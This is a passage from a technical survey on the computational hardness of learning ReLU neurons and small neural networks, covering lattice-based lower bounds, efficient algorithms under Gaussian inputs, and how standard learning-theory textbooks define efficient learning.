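The ReLU is wrong on three of the eight inputs, so its average absolute error is 0.375 if the inputs are uniform. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the error rises to 0.4. If the labels are coin flips, no function of the inputs has an average absolute error below 0.5.

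This difference lets us use an agnostic learner, even an improper one, to find the three relevant bits among n. Following Kalai and his co-authors' argument for halfspaces, we delete each bit in turn and run the learner, here with ε = 0.05 for absolute error. The learner's error must be at most 0.45 if the deleted bit is irrelevant, but cannot fall below 0.5 if it is relevant.

For k bits, the ReLU beats guessing by 0.8/2^k at the same noise rate (if k is even, we flip all the labels first). So ε must be somewhat smaller than 0.8/2^k, but it doesn't have to shrink as n grows if k is fixed. A learner that took time g(ε)·n^c, with a fixed exponent c and any function g, would find k relevant bits in about g(2^(−k))·n^(c+1) steps. The fastest known method takes about n^(0.8k). If k grows slowly enough with n, the learner would solve in polynomial time a problem that experts believe takes longer.

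The learner for the unit sphere has this kind of running time, but it doesn't solve sparse parity, because bit strings have length up to √n, and rescaling them to length 1 shrinks both the ReLU's outputs and its advantage.

### Gaussian inputs

For Gaussian inputs, the fastest known learner that comes within ε of OPT takes time n^(poly(1/ε)). Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren showed that a running time of this form is hard to avoid if LWE is hard. They reused the striped labels from their proof for halfspaces, and under the same assumption these labels are hard to tell from coin flips. When the labels are coin flips, every function has a squared loss of at least 1, so the proof needs a ReLU whose loss on stripes of period T is slightly below 1.

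A halfspace has a jump, which leaves part of one stripe uncancelled, so its correlation with the stripes is of order T. A ReLU has only a kink, so its correlation is at most of order T². It reaches that order if the kink lies in the middle of a stripe, and scaling the ReLU suitably then brings the squared loss down to about 1 − T⁴, leaving out constants. With T = 0.1, the loss falls below 1 by only about 3 × 10^(−8), even without noise. A learner must therefore have a much smaller ε before it can detect the stripes. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, then for ε at most 1/(log n)^(2+c), with c any positive constant, learning takes time at least

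n^(Ω(1/(ε·log² n)^α)) for every α < 1/2,

as long as brute force isn't faster. At ε = 1/(log n)³, this is already more than any polynomial. The best earlier bound for unrestricted algorithms, from sparse noisy parities, had only log(1/ε) in the exponent.

As with halfspaces, a loss within a constant factor of OPT is much easier to achieve. Suppose that w and the best weights w* both have length 1, with an angle θ between them, and that there is no offset. With correct labels, gradient descent on the squared loss moves w towards w* at a rate proportional to sin θ. Wrong labels can change the gradient by at most about √OPT, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gradient descent therefore makes progress until θ is of order √OPT. The mean squared difference between the two neurons' outputs is then of order θ², or OPT, so the total loss is O(OPT). The lower bound doesn't contradict this, because its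 hard instances again have an OPT close to the loss of a trivial answer, in this case "always 0".

The argument is harder to make for a ReLU max(0, w·x − t) with a large threshold t, which outputs 0 on most inputs. If w is far from w*, the two neurons are rarely active on the same inputs, so the pull towards w* can be weaker than the effect of wrong labels. The method in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) averages the activation over added Gaussian noise, which spreads the signal over more inputs, and reduces the averaging as w approaches w*. This gives a constant factor for all increasing activations that don't grow too fast, if the learner knows the activation.

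Wang and colleagues removed that last condition in August 2025. For each value of w·x, their algorithm averages y times the part of x perpendicular to w. These averages tend to point from w towards w*, and an eigenvector computation extracts their common direction without using the activation. For increasing activations of bounded steepness, the number of examples needed is about n² times a polynomial in 1/ε, the steepness and the length of the weights. The factor multiplying OPT is the same constant for all such activations and all dimensions. The result also covers halfspaces with an offset.

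If the best ReLU is positive on only a fraction p of the inputs, most random examples have the label 0 and give little information about w. The newest result, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026), reduces the number of labels needed by letting the learner request the label of any point it chooses. Once it has found one point with a positive label, it can query others nearby. With clean labels, this takes about 1/p + n queries. For n = 100 and p = 0.001, that is about 1,100, whereas collecting 100 positive labels from random examples takes about 100,000. The paper's algorithm achieves nearly the same saving with arbitrary label errors and still reaches O(OPT) + ε. Choosing which points to label from a random pool of inputs isn't enough for this unless the pool is larger than any polynomial in n.

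All these constant-factor guarantees rely on assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma note that without any such assumption, getting within any constant factor of OPT is computationally intractable. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that achieves a loss proportional to √OPT for distributions with bounded second moments, so when OPT is 1%, the guaranteed loss is roughly 10%. Wang and colleagues also say it is an open question whether an efficient learner can achieve a constant factor for a ReLU with an arbitrary offset under any broad family of distributions beyond the Gaussian.

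### The cosine neuron

The positive results so far need an increasing activation. Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna (2021) studied a neuron that outputs cos(2πγ(w·x)) on Gaussian inputs x, where w has length 1 and γ is about 2√n. Its output oscillates many times as x moves in the secret direction w.

The pseudo-dimension of this class is infinite for n ≥ 2, because its functions can produce every pattern of high and low outputs on points at very different distances along one line, much as the functions sin(θx) do. But Gaussian inputs are almost never that far from the origin, and directions that differ by much less than 1/γ give nearly the same outputs. A learner therefore has only about γ^n directions to tell apart, and if it has unlimited time, on the order of n·log n examples are enough to find a good one.

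Averages give almost no information about w. For two directions v and w, the average product of the neurons' outputs is

½·[e^(−2π²γ²|v−w|²) + e^(−2π²γ²|v+w|²)].

With n = 100 and γ = 20, this is below 10^(−3000) whenever v is at least 60 degrees from both w and −w. There are exponentially many directions with every pair separated in this way, so the neurons are almost uncorrelated, as different parities are. By the same argument as for parities, a learner that sees only averages of the label times functions of the input needs either exponentially many averages or impossibly precise ones. Gradient descent on the squared loss uses averages of this kind. Le Song and colleagues proved a statistical query (SQ) lower bound for such functions in 2017.

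Small noise makes the problem hard for every kind of algorithm. In continuous LWE, the label of x is z = γ(w·x) + e (mod 1). Cosine has period 2π, so cos(2πz) equals cos(2πγ(w·x) + 2πe), which is the neuron's output with a small error. If z is random, so is cos(2πz), and x does not help predict it. A learner that predicts noisy cosine neurons slightly better than a constant would therefore solve continuous LWE, and with it the worst-case lattice problems. The errors in this reduction depend on the input, so Song, Zadik and Bruna's theorem requires a learner that tolerates small adversarial errors. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extended the theorem to ordinary Gaussian noise by adding more noise to the labels, which masks the dependence. The noise can be as small as one over any polynomial in n.

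If the noise is exponentially small, however, the LLL algorithm recovers w in polynomial time, as it does for continuous LWE. In one dimension, without the condition on the length of w, the unknown is the frequency g = γw. Each label gives the position within a turn, up to its sign, but not the number of complete turns. Suppose the input 1 has label cos(2π·0.3) and the input 0.7 has label cos(2π·0.39). Then g is a whole number plus or minus 0.3, and 0.7g is a whole number plus or minus 0.39. The smallest positive solution is g = 2.3, since 0.7 · 2.3 = 1.61 = 2 − 0.39.

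In n dimensions, the method takes n + 1 examples and works as follows:

1. Compute θᵢ = arccos(yᵢ)/(2π) from each label, so that γ(w·xᵢ) = ±θᵢ + kᵢ for an unknown sign and an unknown whole number kᵢ.
2. Find numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σλᵢxᵢ = 0. These exist because there are more inputs than dimensions.
3. The unknown w now drops out, leaving Σλᵢ(±θᵢ + kᵢ) = 0. Use LLL to find the signs and whole numbers that satisfy this equation.
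4. Solve the linear equations from the first step for w.

Trying all signs and whole numbers in step 3 would take exponential time. LLL instead treats the equation as a search for a short vector in a lattice. It is only guaranteed to find a vector at most an exponential factor longer than the shortest, but if the labels have enough correct digits, every unrelated solution is longer by more than that factor. With polynomially small noise, the equation holds only approximately, and many other combinations of whole numbers fit equally well, so the fit no longer identifies the right one.

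## Networks with one or two hidden layers

A ReLU network with one hidden layer feeds its input x to k neurons and outputs a weighted sum of their results,

a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x + b_k).

With two hidden layers, a second set of neurons processes the outputs of the first before the final sum. For yes/no labels, we take the sign of the output.

### The VC dimension of a small network

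Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that ReLU networks with W weights (including offsets) and L layers (including the output layer) have VC dimension at most of order WL log W. Some of these networks have VC dimension at least of order WL log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight. The same bounds hold for the pseudo-dimension.

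The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels in its binary digits. For example, a weight of 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625, stores the labels 1, 0, 1. In the lower-bound construction, the first layer selects one of many such weights according to the input, and the later layers read its digits. A deeper network can read more digits, which is why the depth L appears in the bound.

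Bartlett and colleagues' explicit upper bound gives the following figures for small networks. The number of examples is again d/ε, with ε = 0.05 and constants left out.

| Network with 100 inputs | Weights | VC dimension | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 1,021 | at most 19,500 | 390,000 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons each | 1,131 | at most 37,000 | 740,000 |

Samples of this size are easy to collect in many applications. But if each weight of the smaller network has 16 bits, an exhaustive search has to try about 10^4,918 settings.

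### Hardness for arbitrary inputs

In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) note that a network with about T² neurons in about T layers can compute anything a computer can compute in T steps. Deep networks can therefore compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict. This left open how few layers and neurons are enough to make learning hard.

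One hidden layer is enough to make learning hard if the inputs can have any distribution. Daniely and Vardi derived this from the local generators they used for intersections of halfspaces. In their proof, the labels follow a DNF with a fixed number of terms. One ReLU neuron can compute each term exactly, and since at most one term is true on any example, the neurons' outputs sum to the label. So if the local generators exist, no efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks in which the number of hidden neurons grows with n, however slowly.

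For a fixed number k of neurons, Daniely and Vardi again get a lower bound of n^(βk) from their stronger assumption. The conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett would allow β = 1/21 here, which gives about n^4.8 for 100 neurons.

These results concern exact labels and improper learners, so they go further than Blum and Rivest's theorem that fitting a network of three threshold neurons is NP-complete. However, they require fairly large weights. Livni and colleagues show that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons are efficiently learnable if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most a constant. If the sum can grow in proportion to n, learning is hard under an assumption about random formulas.

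The difficulty of learning also depends on the activation function. If each neuron squares its weighted sum, a network with one hidden layer computes a quadratic polynomial. With 100 inputs, this polynomial has 5,151 coefficients, which a learner can fit directly. Each further layer doubles the degree, so three hidden layers require about 3.5 × 10^11 coefficients. With n inputs, the method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of layers, but Livni and colleagues prove hardness once the number of layers grows like log n.

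### From bit strings to Gaussian inputs

Daniely and Vardi also found a way to turn hardness for random bit strings into hardness for Gaussian inputs, without adding any label noise. Let f be a network that is hard to learn from uniformly random bits. Each example (x, y) of f becomes a Gaussian example as follows:

1. Draw n Gaussian numbers, and make the i-th positive if xᵢ = 1 and negative if xᵢ = 0. The resulting vector z has the standard Gaussian distribution.
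2. Compute a penalty that is large whenever some coordinate of z is very close to 0.
3. Use max(0, y − penalty) as the new label.

A network can produce exactly these labels by recovering the bits from the signs of z, applying f, subtracting the penalty and applying a final ReLU. The penalty is necessary because ReLUs with moderate weights can only compute a steep ramp, not a jump. If the ramp runs from −0.0001 to 0.0001, about 0.8% of Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions have at least one coordinate in that range, and the network would recover the wrong bits for them. The penalty makes the label 0 for all these inputs, whatever the value of f.

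The ramps and the final ReLU each add a layer, so this proof shows hardness for three hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) reduced the number to two in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They use functions that depend only on a number h(x) that takes few values. For example, a parity depends only on how many of its relevant bits are 1. For each value t, a group of neurons in a single layer checks both that h(x) = t and that no coordinate is on the ramp.

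Chen and colleagues used parities to prove, without any computational assumption, that no efficient statistical query (SQ) learner can learn these networks to small error. This was unexpected because Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had found an efficient SQ learner for any class of real-valued functions in which two different functions almost never give the same output. Their result does not apply to the networks built from parities, because any two of those networks give the same output on a sizeable share of inputs.

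A learner can learn these networks efficiently by reading the bits off the signs of z and using Gaussian elimination. To show hardness for all algorithms, Chen and colleagues use learning with rounding (LWR), a variant of LWE without random errors. In LWR, the learner sees s·x modulo q, rounded to a coarser scale. An efficient learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve LWR in quasi-polynomial time.

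The evidence that LWR is hard is weaker than the evidence for LWE. When q is polynomial in n, the standard reduction from LWE works only for a number of examples fixed in advance, whereas a learner may use any polynomial number. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removes this limitation with a different rounding rule, which rounds many linear measurements of the secret together and adds the results modulo q. Networks with two hidden layers can compute the resulting labels. If worst-case problems on general lattices are hard for quantum computers, no efficient learner, even a quantum one, can learn such networks from any polynomial number of exact examples. The inputs are uniform on a finite grid rather than Gaussian. A learner with unlimited time needs only O(N) examples when the secret has N entries. The proofs of the main theorems have been checked in Lean.

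Chen, Klivans and Meka give an algorithm that efficiently learns networks with one hidden layer if the learner can ask for the network's output at any point, as someone could when trying to copy a network that a company offers online. But Chen and colleagues show that if LWE is hard, networks with some larger constant number of layers remain hard to learn even with such queries.

### One hidden layer with Gaussian inputs

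Li and colleagues proved hardness for one hidden layer by building a periodic function out of ReLUs. They start from a triangle wave φ with period 1, which rises and falls between −1/4 and 1/4 with slopes +1 and −1. Each ReLU changes the slope of the sum at one point, so a network needs one neuron for each corner of the wave. For any whole number R, the function

max(0, z + R) − max(0, z − R) + 2·Σ [max(0, z + R + 1/4 − k) − max(0, z + R + 3/4 − k)],

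with k running from 1 to 2R, equals φ(z) exactly between −R and R and is 0 everywhere else. It uses 4R + 2 neurons.

Now set z = γ(w·x) for a secret direction w of length 1, with γ = 2√n. For Gaussian x, w·x is a standard normal variable and rarely exceeds a few times √(log n), so a finite piece of the wave is enough. With n = 100, γ is 20, so R = 100 covers all values of w·x between −5 and 5. This takes 402 neurons and leaves out fewer than one input in a million. In general, slightly more than √(n log n) neurons suffice.

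From here the proof follows the one for the cosine neuron, with φ in place of the cosine. The exact match with φ matters because the Gaussian noise added in that proof might not hide an approximation error. If worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than always answering the mean. The label noise can again be as small as one over any polynomial in n, and smaller still under stronger lattice assumptions, but the proof doesn't cover exponentially small noise or exact labels.

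### Where efficient learning is possible

All hidden neurons in this construction have the same weight vector and differ only in their offsets. In 2021, Pranjal Awasthi, Alex Tang and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan gave an efficient algorithm for the opposite case, where the weight vectors are far from linearly dependent. The algorithm works for Gaussian inputs and allows offsets.

In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the condition on the weight vectors for networks that have no offsets and only positive output weights aᵢ. The running time and number of examples for the algorithm in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* are polynomial in n, k and 1/ε. Earlier algorithms took more than polynomial time in k or in 1/ε.

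The algorithm uses the fact that max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The average of y·x reveals the linear part of the network, and subtracting it leaves a positive combination of the terms |wᵢ·x|. From higher-order averages, the learner can then estimate the matrix

Σ aᵢ·(wᵢ·u)^(2p)·wᵢwᵢᵀ

for a random vector u, where each wᵢ has length 1. Suppose |w₁·u| happens to be twice as large as |w₂·u|. With p = 5, the first neuron then gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second, if a₁ = a₂. If w₁ stands out in this way from all the others, the matrix's leading eigenvector points almost along w₁ or −w₁. Repeating this with many vectors u gives a list of rough directions, which the algorithm refines, tests and prunes in further rounds.

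Zheng (2026) reached essentially the same result at almost the same time in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, and also covered labels that no such network fits exactly. For those labels, the guarantee worsens roughly in proportion to k³.

If the output weights can have both signs, contributions from different neurons can cancel. Learners that use only correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs then need more than polynomial time, even with exact labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that their algorithm is such a learner, so it doesn't extend directly to this case. The table shows what is known for Gaussian inputs.

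| Network | Labels | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no offsets | exact or with independent noise | polynomial |
| One hidden layer, weight vectors far from dependent | exact | polynomial |
| One hidden layer of k neurons, output weights of both signs | exact | (nk/ε)^O(k) |
| One hidden layer of many neurons, both signs, no offsets | exact | unknown whether polynomial |
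| One hidden layer of slightly more than √(n log n) neurons, both signs, offsets | small Gaussian noise | more than polynomial, if lattice problems are hard |
| Two hidden layers | exact | more than polynomial, if LWR takes more than quasi-polynomial time |

### Why training works in practice

People train much larger networks every day, usually with some form of gradient descent, and the results often predict well. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which only rule out an efficient learner that succeeds for every network in a class. A successful application also doesn't show that the learner came close to the best network of a given size. A user may be satisfied with 5% error without knowing that some small network achieves 1%.

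Still, something must make practical problems easier than the hard instances. One explanation is that the labels in those instances hide cryptographic secrets, whereas the labels in real data do not. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that such hardness theorems don't show that practical networks cannot be learned, and don't replace the study of natural data. The hard instances are clearly artificial, but it is a conjecture that real data have some property that makes learning easy, since nobody has described photographs or text precisely enough to prove it. A simple input distribution can't be the whole explanation, because networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even with Gaussian inputs. Some data that people could collect should also be hard to learn from. If RSA is secure, a network trained on ciphertexts labelled with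 the last bit of each message should do no better than guessing.

Another explanation is that practitioners use larger networks than they need. Livni and colleagues show why this helps fit the sample. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. If the learner sets all weights below the output at random, the neurons' outputs on the examples will very probably be linearly independent. The learner can then solve linear equations to find output weights that reproduce every label exactly. By contrast, the training loss of a single neuron can have exponentially many bad local minima.

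The same method fits coin-flip labels just as well, so a perfect fit is no evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Livni and colleagues say that networks this large will overfit in any reasonable setting. In experiments they reported in 2014, networks larger than necessary were easier to train, as practitioners had already noticed. How much extra neurons improve prediction on real data is an empirical question. They can't help an efficient learner on the hard instances, because the theorems for improper learners already cover learners that output a larger network.

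More data than the minimum can also make learning faster. This has been proved for halfspaces on sparse inputs, and it may partly explain why training networks works in practice. But the hardness results for one and two hidden layers apply to learners with any polynomial number of examples, so a polynomial increase in data would not make those instances easy.

The weights in the hard instances are also very special. In 2020, Daniely and Vardi showed that when the inputs can have any distribution, networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn even if their weights come from a natural random distribution. Their result assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute.

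Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) studied a milder change in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*. An adversary chooses the network, and then every weight and offset receives a small amount of Gaussian noise. The learner may take longer if the noise is smaller, in polynomial proportion. For one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the noise makes efficient learning possible, because it almost certainly moves the weight vectors far enough from linear dependence for the algorithm of Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan. But if local generators exist, two further cases remain hard:

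- networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output, even with Gaussian inputs;
- networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU at the output, when the inputs are independent random bits with a little Gaussian noise added.

So random perturbation has been proven to help in one case and, under this assumption, to fail in the others. Neither theorem covers networks with a few hidden layers, completely random weights and Gaussian inputs. For random networks on bit strings, the only lower bounds Chen and colleagues cite are for correlation-based learners, and they apply only when the number of layers grows faster than log n.

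## How the textbooks treat the question

The standard textbooks define efficient learning differently, and the definition can change whether a class counts as efficiently learnable. Halfspaces on bit strings are efficiently learnable under the definition in *An introduction to computational learning theory* (Kearns and Vazirani, 1994). They are not efficiently learnable under the definition in *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999), unless RP = NP. The results differ because the first definition assumes correct labels, while the second allows arbitrary ones.

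Two later textbooks are *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and *Foundations of Machine Learning*, by Mehryar Mohri, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Ameet Talwalkar, whose second edition appeared in 2018. The four definitions compare as follows:

| Textbook | Labels | Form of the answer | Time may grow polynomially with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Vazirani | correct | any class that is fast to evaluate | n, target size, 1/ε, 1/δ |
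| Anthony and Bartlett | arbitrary | a function from the class | n, 1/ε, log(1/δ) |
| *Understanding Machine Learning* | arbitrary | anything fast to evaluate | n, 1/ε, 1/δ |
| Mohri and colleagues | correct | no restriction in the definition | n, target size, 1/ε, 1/δ |

### What follows from the differences

The size of the target matters most for DNF formulas. Every Boolean function is a DNF with enough terms, so the class of all DNFs on n bits has VC dimension 2^n, which is about a million for n = 20. If the running time may depend only on n, ε and δ, no learner for this class is efficient, because it needs too many examples. If the time may also grow with the number of terms, the number of examples no longer settles whether DNFs are efficiently learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David can ask the same question by choosing a suitable sequence of classes, such as DNFs with at most n² terms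 on n variables. They point out that the answer can depend on the choice of sequence. For example, exhaustive search is efficient if the n-th class has n members, but not if it has 2^n.

A class of infinite VC dimension can also be efficiently learnable if the sample size and running time may grow with the size of the target. The class of all finite unions of intervals on the real line has infinite VC dimension, because unions of k intervals have VC dimension 2k. But a learner can sort its examples and turn each unbroken run of positive ones into an interval, which never produces more intervals than the target has. For a target with ten intervals, d = 20, so d/ε gives about 400 examples at ε = 0.05. If k is unknown, the learner can try larger and larger samples and test each result on fresh data.

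In *How to Build a Better Guesser*, a 1999 review of Kearns and Vazirani's book, Shalizi correctly notes that some classes of infinite VC dimension are efficiently learnable. But he also writes that any class of finite VC dimension is efficiently learnable, in time proportional to the dimension. The number of examples needed is proportional to the dimension, but the computation time need not be. The two are easy to confuse in his review because he introduces efficiency as a limit on how often the learner may ask for an example.

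Anthony and Bartlett's definition doesn't require answers to be fast to evaluate, but it doesn't need to, because their learner must output a network of the given kind, and such a network is quick to evaluate. Mohri and his co-authors limit only the learning algorithm's running time, so their definition, read literally, would accept a learner that merely stores the sample.

The dependence on δ does not affect whether a class can be learned efficiently. If a learner succeeds with probability 1/2, the chance that 20 independent runs all fail is below one in a million, and a good run can be identified by testing the results on fresh examples. So any learner that is efficient for δ = 1/2 can reach a smaller δ with on the order of log(1/δ) runs.

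Linear programming, the standard learner for halfspaces, takes longer when the coordinates of real-valued inputs have more bits. The formal definition of efficient learning in *Understanding Machine Learning* doesn't let the running time depend on the number of bits, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover this learner, although Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call linear programming efficient in chapter 9. Anthony and Bartlett avoid the problem by fixing the number of bits per coordinate.

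### Kearns and Vazirani (1994)

*An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, by Kearns and Vazirani, is still the best textbook on hardness that holds whatever form the learner's answer takes. Section 1.4 proves that three-term DNFs are hard to learn properly, and section 1.5 shows how to get around this. Kearns and Vazirani then widen their definition of learning, which at first covered only proper learners.

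Kearns and Vazirani explain in chapter 2 when finding a hypothesis that fits the data amounts to learning. Suppose a learner always finds a hypothesis that fits the sample and takes at most b bits to write down. There are about 2^b such hypotheses, so the bound for finite classes applies with b·ln 2 in place of ln|C|. For b = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 14,000 examples are enough. The hypothesis may get longer as the sample size m grows, provided its length grows more slowly than m^β for some β < 1. Memorising the sample doesn't qualify, because a stored copy grows in proportion to m. This argument doesn't use the VC dimension, which the book introduces in chapter 3.

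Chapter 4 covers boosting, and chapter 5 covers random label noise and statistical queries. In chapter 6, the authors prove that small Boolean circuits are hard to learn, whatever form the hypothesis takes, if RSA with exponent 3 is secure. Chapter 7 shows how to transfer hardness from one class to another, including from formulas to finite automata, and chapter 8 gives Angluin's algorithm for learning automata with queries.

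The book predates LWE by 11 years, so it includes none of the lattice-based evidence about halfspaces and neurons. Its chapter on boosting also predates AdaBoost, the much simpler method that most courses now teach. The book has still lasted well. Valiant used it as the textbook for a Harvard course, as recorded in the course notes *Computational Learning Theory* (Zhang and Wang, 2020). Kearns's *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, which is free on his website, covers the early cryptographic results in more detail.

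### Anthony and Bartlett (1999)

Twenty of this book's 26 chapters are mainly about how many examples a learner needs. Chapters 3 to 5 cover the VC dimension and the sample bounds, chapters 6 to 8 cover the VC dimension of neural networks, and chapters 9 to 21 cover real-valued outputs. The last part, chapters 22 to 26, covers computation.

Theorem 23.6 combines the two subjects. It takes the equivalence between efficient proper learning and finding a concept that fits the sample, and extends it to arbitrary labels. The VC dimension must still grow at most polynomially with n, but the randomised algorithm must now perform ERM on any sample. No such theorem could hold for improper learning, because three-term DNFs are easy to learn improperly even though ERM for them is NP-hard.

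Section 24.2 contains a short proof that ERM for halfspaces on bit strings is NP-hard. It starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph. Each example has 2n bits, two for each of the n vertices:

- for each vertex i, a positive example has 1s at positions i and n + i;
- for each edge between i and j, one negative example has 1s at i and j, and another has 1s at n + i and n + j.

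Given a vertex cover, set both weights to −1 for every vertex in it and to +1 for every other vertex, and let the halfspace accept an input if the weights in it add up to at least 1. Each edge has an end in the cover, so the weights in an edge example add up to at most 0, and the halfspace correctly rejects it. It makes mistakes only on the examples for vertices in the cover.

Conversely, suppose a halfspace accepts the examples for both ends of an edge. The four weights in those examples then add up to at least twice the threshold. The edge's two negative examples divide the same four weights between them, so at least one of these negative examples reaches the threshold, and the halfspace wrongly accepts it. Every edge therefore has a mistake on one of its own examples or on the example for one of its ends. Picking one vertex for each mistake gives a vertex cover, so the minimum number of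 mistakes equals the size of the smallest cover.

Anthony and Bartlett's illustration is a graph with four vertices and the edges 12, 23, 14 and 13, which produces twelve examples. Vertices 1 and 2 cover all the edges, but no single vertex does, so the best halfspace makes two mistakes.

Section 24.3 shows that this problem becomes easy if at most k weights may be nonzero, for a fixed k. The number of labellings then grows only polynomially with m and n, so a learner can try them all.

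In Chapter 25, *Hardness Results for Feed-Forward Networks*, Anthony and Bartlett (1999) deal with small networks. They start with threshold networks whose output neuron must compute an AND, a restriction they call somewhat unusual. They then allow any threshold neuron at the output, but need real-valued inputs for the proof. For sigmoid networks, they show that even approximately minimising the error on the sample is NP-hard. Chapter 26 gives two positive results, including one based on boosting.

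Since the definition covers only proper learning, none of these theorems rules out an efficient learner that outputs a hypothesis outside the class. Daniely's theorem in 2015 gave the first strong evidence that such learners also fail for halfspaces with arbitrary label errors.

### Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014)

Chapter 8 of *Understanding Machine Learning* is the shortest good introduction to the running time of learning. Both books above have several chapters on computational complexity, so the description at the front of *Understanding Machine Learning* exaggerates in listing it among the topics that earlier textbooks had not addressed.

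One of the chapter's examples is the class of all rules that a C++ program of at most 10,000 bits can compute. In the realizable case, the bound for finite classes gives about 139,000 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which many companies could collect in a day. Exhaustive search would have to go through about 10^3010 programs.

The chapter then works through axis-aligned boxes and ANDs of literals, which are easy to fit when the labels are correct and NP-hard to fit as well as possible when they aren't. It states the hardness theorem for three-term DNFs without a full proof. The exercises use a similar colouring argument for intersections of three or more halfspaces. Another exercise is to give an algorithm that finds the best interval on a line for m examples with arbitrary labels, in time of order m². A faster method sorts the examples, scores each positive one +1 and each negative one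 −1, and finds the unbroken stretch with the highest total in a single pass through the sorted list.

Section 8.4 outlines the cryptographic argument in two pages and refers to Kearns and Vazirani for the details. Chapter 6 gives the main ideas behind the sample bounds, and chapter 28 gives the full proofs. Section 20.5 shows that ERM is NP-hard for networks with one small hidden layer of threshold neurons. It adds that trying to avoid this hardness with larger networks or other activations is probably "doomed to fail", because intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn even if the learner can output any form of predictor. This hardness holds for arbitrary inputs, but efficient learners now exist for several kinds of network with Gaussian inputs, most of them found after the book came out. The book also predates Daniely's theorem and the 2019 algorithm for halfspaces with Massart noise.

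### Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2018)

*Foundations of Machine Learning* is mainly about sample bounds and the analysis of practical methods. Chapter 2 defines efficient PAC learning and uses three-term DNFs to show that whether a class can be learned efficiently can depend on how the learner represents its hypothesis. Chapter 3 covers the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the actual sample and often gives tighter bounds. Chapter 16, on automata, returns to hardness and discusses learning with queries, but the book does not give proofs of hardness. The second edition came out a year before the Massart noise algorithm and several years before the lattice-based results on halfspaces, so it covers neither.

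### Surveys and lecture notes

The newest overview is Servedio's *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Section 3 surveys efficient algorithms, and section 4 surveys hardness results, with most of the emphasis on those that hold whatever form of hypothesis the learner outputs. Vitaly Feldman's *Hardness of Proper Learning*, an entry in the 2016 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Algorithms*, covers hardness results for learners that must output a hypothesis from the class being learned. Feldman also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on statistical query learning.

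Blum's five pages of lecture notes cover both kinds of hardness result. His proof that ERM for halfspaces is NP-hard uses independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them and are the complements of vertex covers. The proof uses n bits per example, compared with 2n in Anthony and Bartlett's, but it repeats each negative example so many times that misclassifying one never reduces the total number of mistakes. The notes also summarise Daniely's theorem, which makes them a useful supplement to the 2014 textbook.

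The slides of Lecture 13, *Computational hardness in PAC learning*, carefully prove the theorem for three-term DNFs but omit the word "proper" from its statement. Several slides later, they show how to learn the same class efficiently with 3-CNFs. The slides also use "3-DNF" for a DNF with three terms, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do in places. Blum follows the more common convention, using "2-DNF" for a DNF whose terms have at most two literals each. Under that convention, 3-DNFs are easy to learn properly, by the same deletion method as 3-CNFs with the roles of positive and negative examples exchanged.

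The most useful recent textbook on statistical query lower bounds is *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2023), by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane. Most of it concerns estimation from corrupted data, but chapter 8 develops the method behind the parallel pancakes. Readers interested in hardness based on lattice problems still need the research papers.

### An order of reading

| Question | Where to read about it |
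|---|---|
| Why the VC dimension determines the sample size | *Understanding Machine Learning*, chapters 6 and 28 |
| Why the form of the answer matters | Kearns and Vazirani, sections 1.4 and 1.5 |
| Why some classes are hard to learn in any form | Kearns and Vazirani, chapters 6 and 7 |
| Why wrong labels make halfspaces hard | Anthony and Bartlett, chapter 24; Blum, sections 2.4 and 3.2 |
| Why small networks are hard to fit | Anthony and Bartlett, chapter 25 |
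| What learners can do with averages alone | Kearns and Vazirani, chapter 5; Diakonikolas and Kane, chapter 8 |

Someone who knows basic probability and algorithms can start with chapters 2 to 4 and 6 of *Understanding Machine Learning*, then read chapter 8 and do its third and fourth exercises, on the hardness of ERM and of proper learning. For a gentler start, Servedio recommends chapter 5 of Valiant's *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), a book for a general audience.

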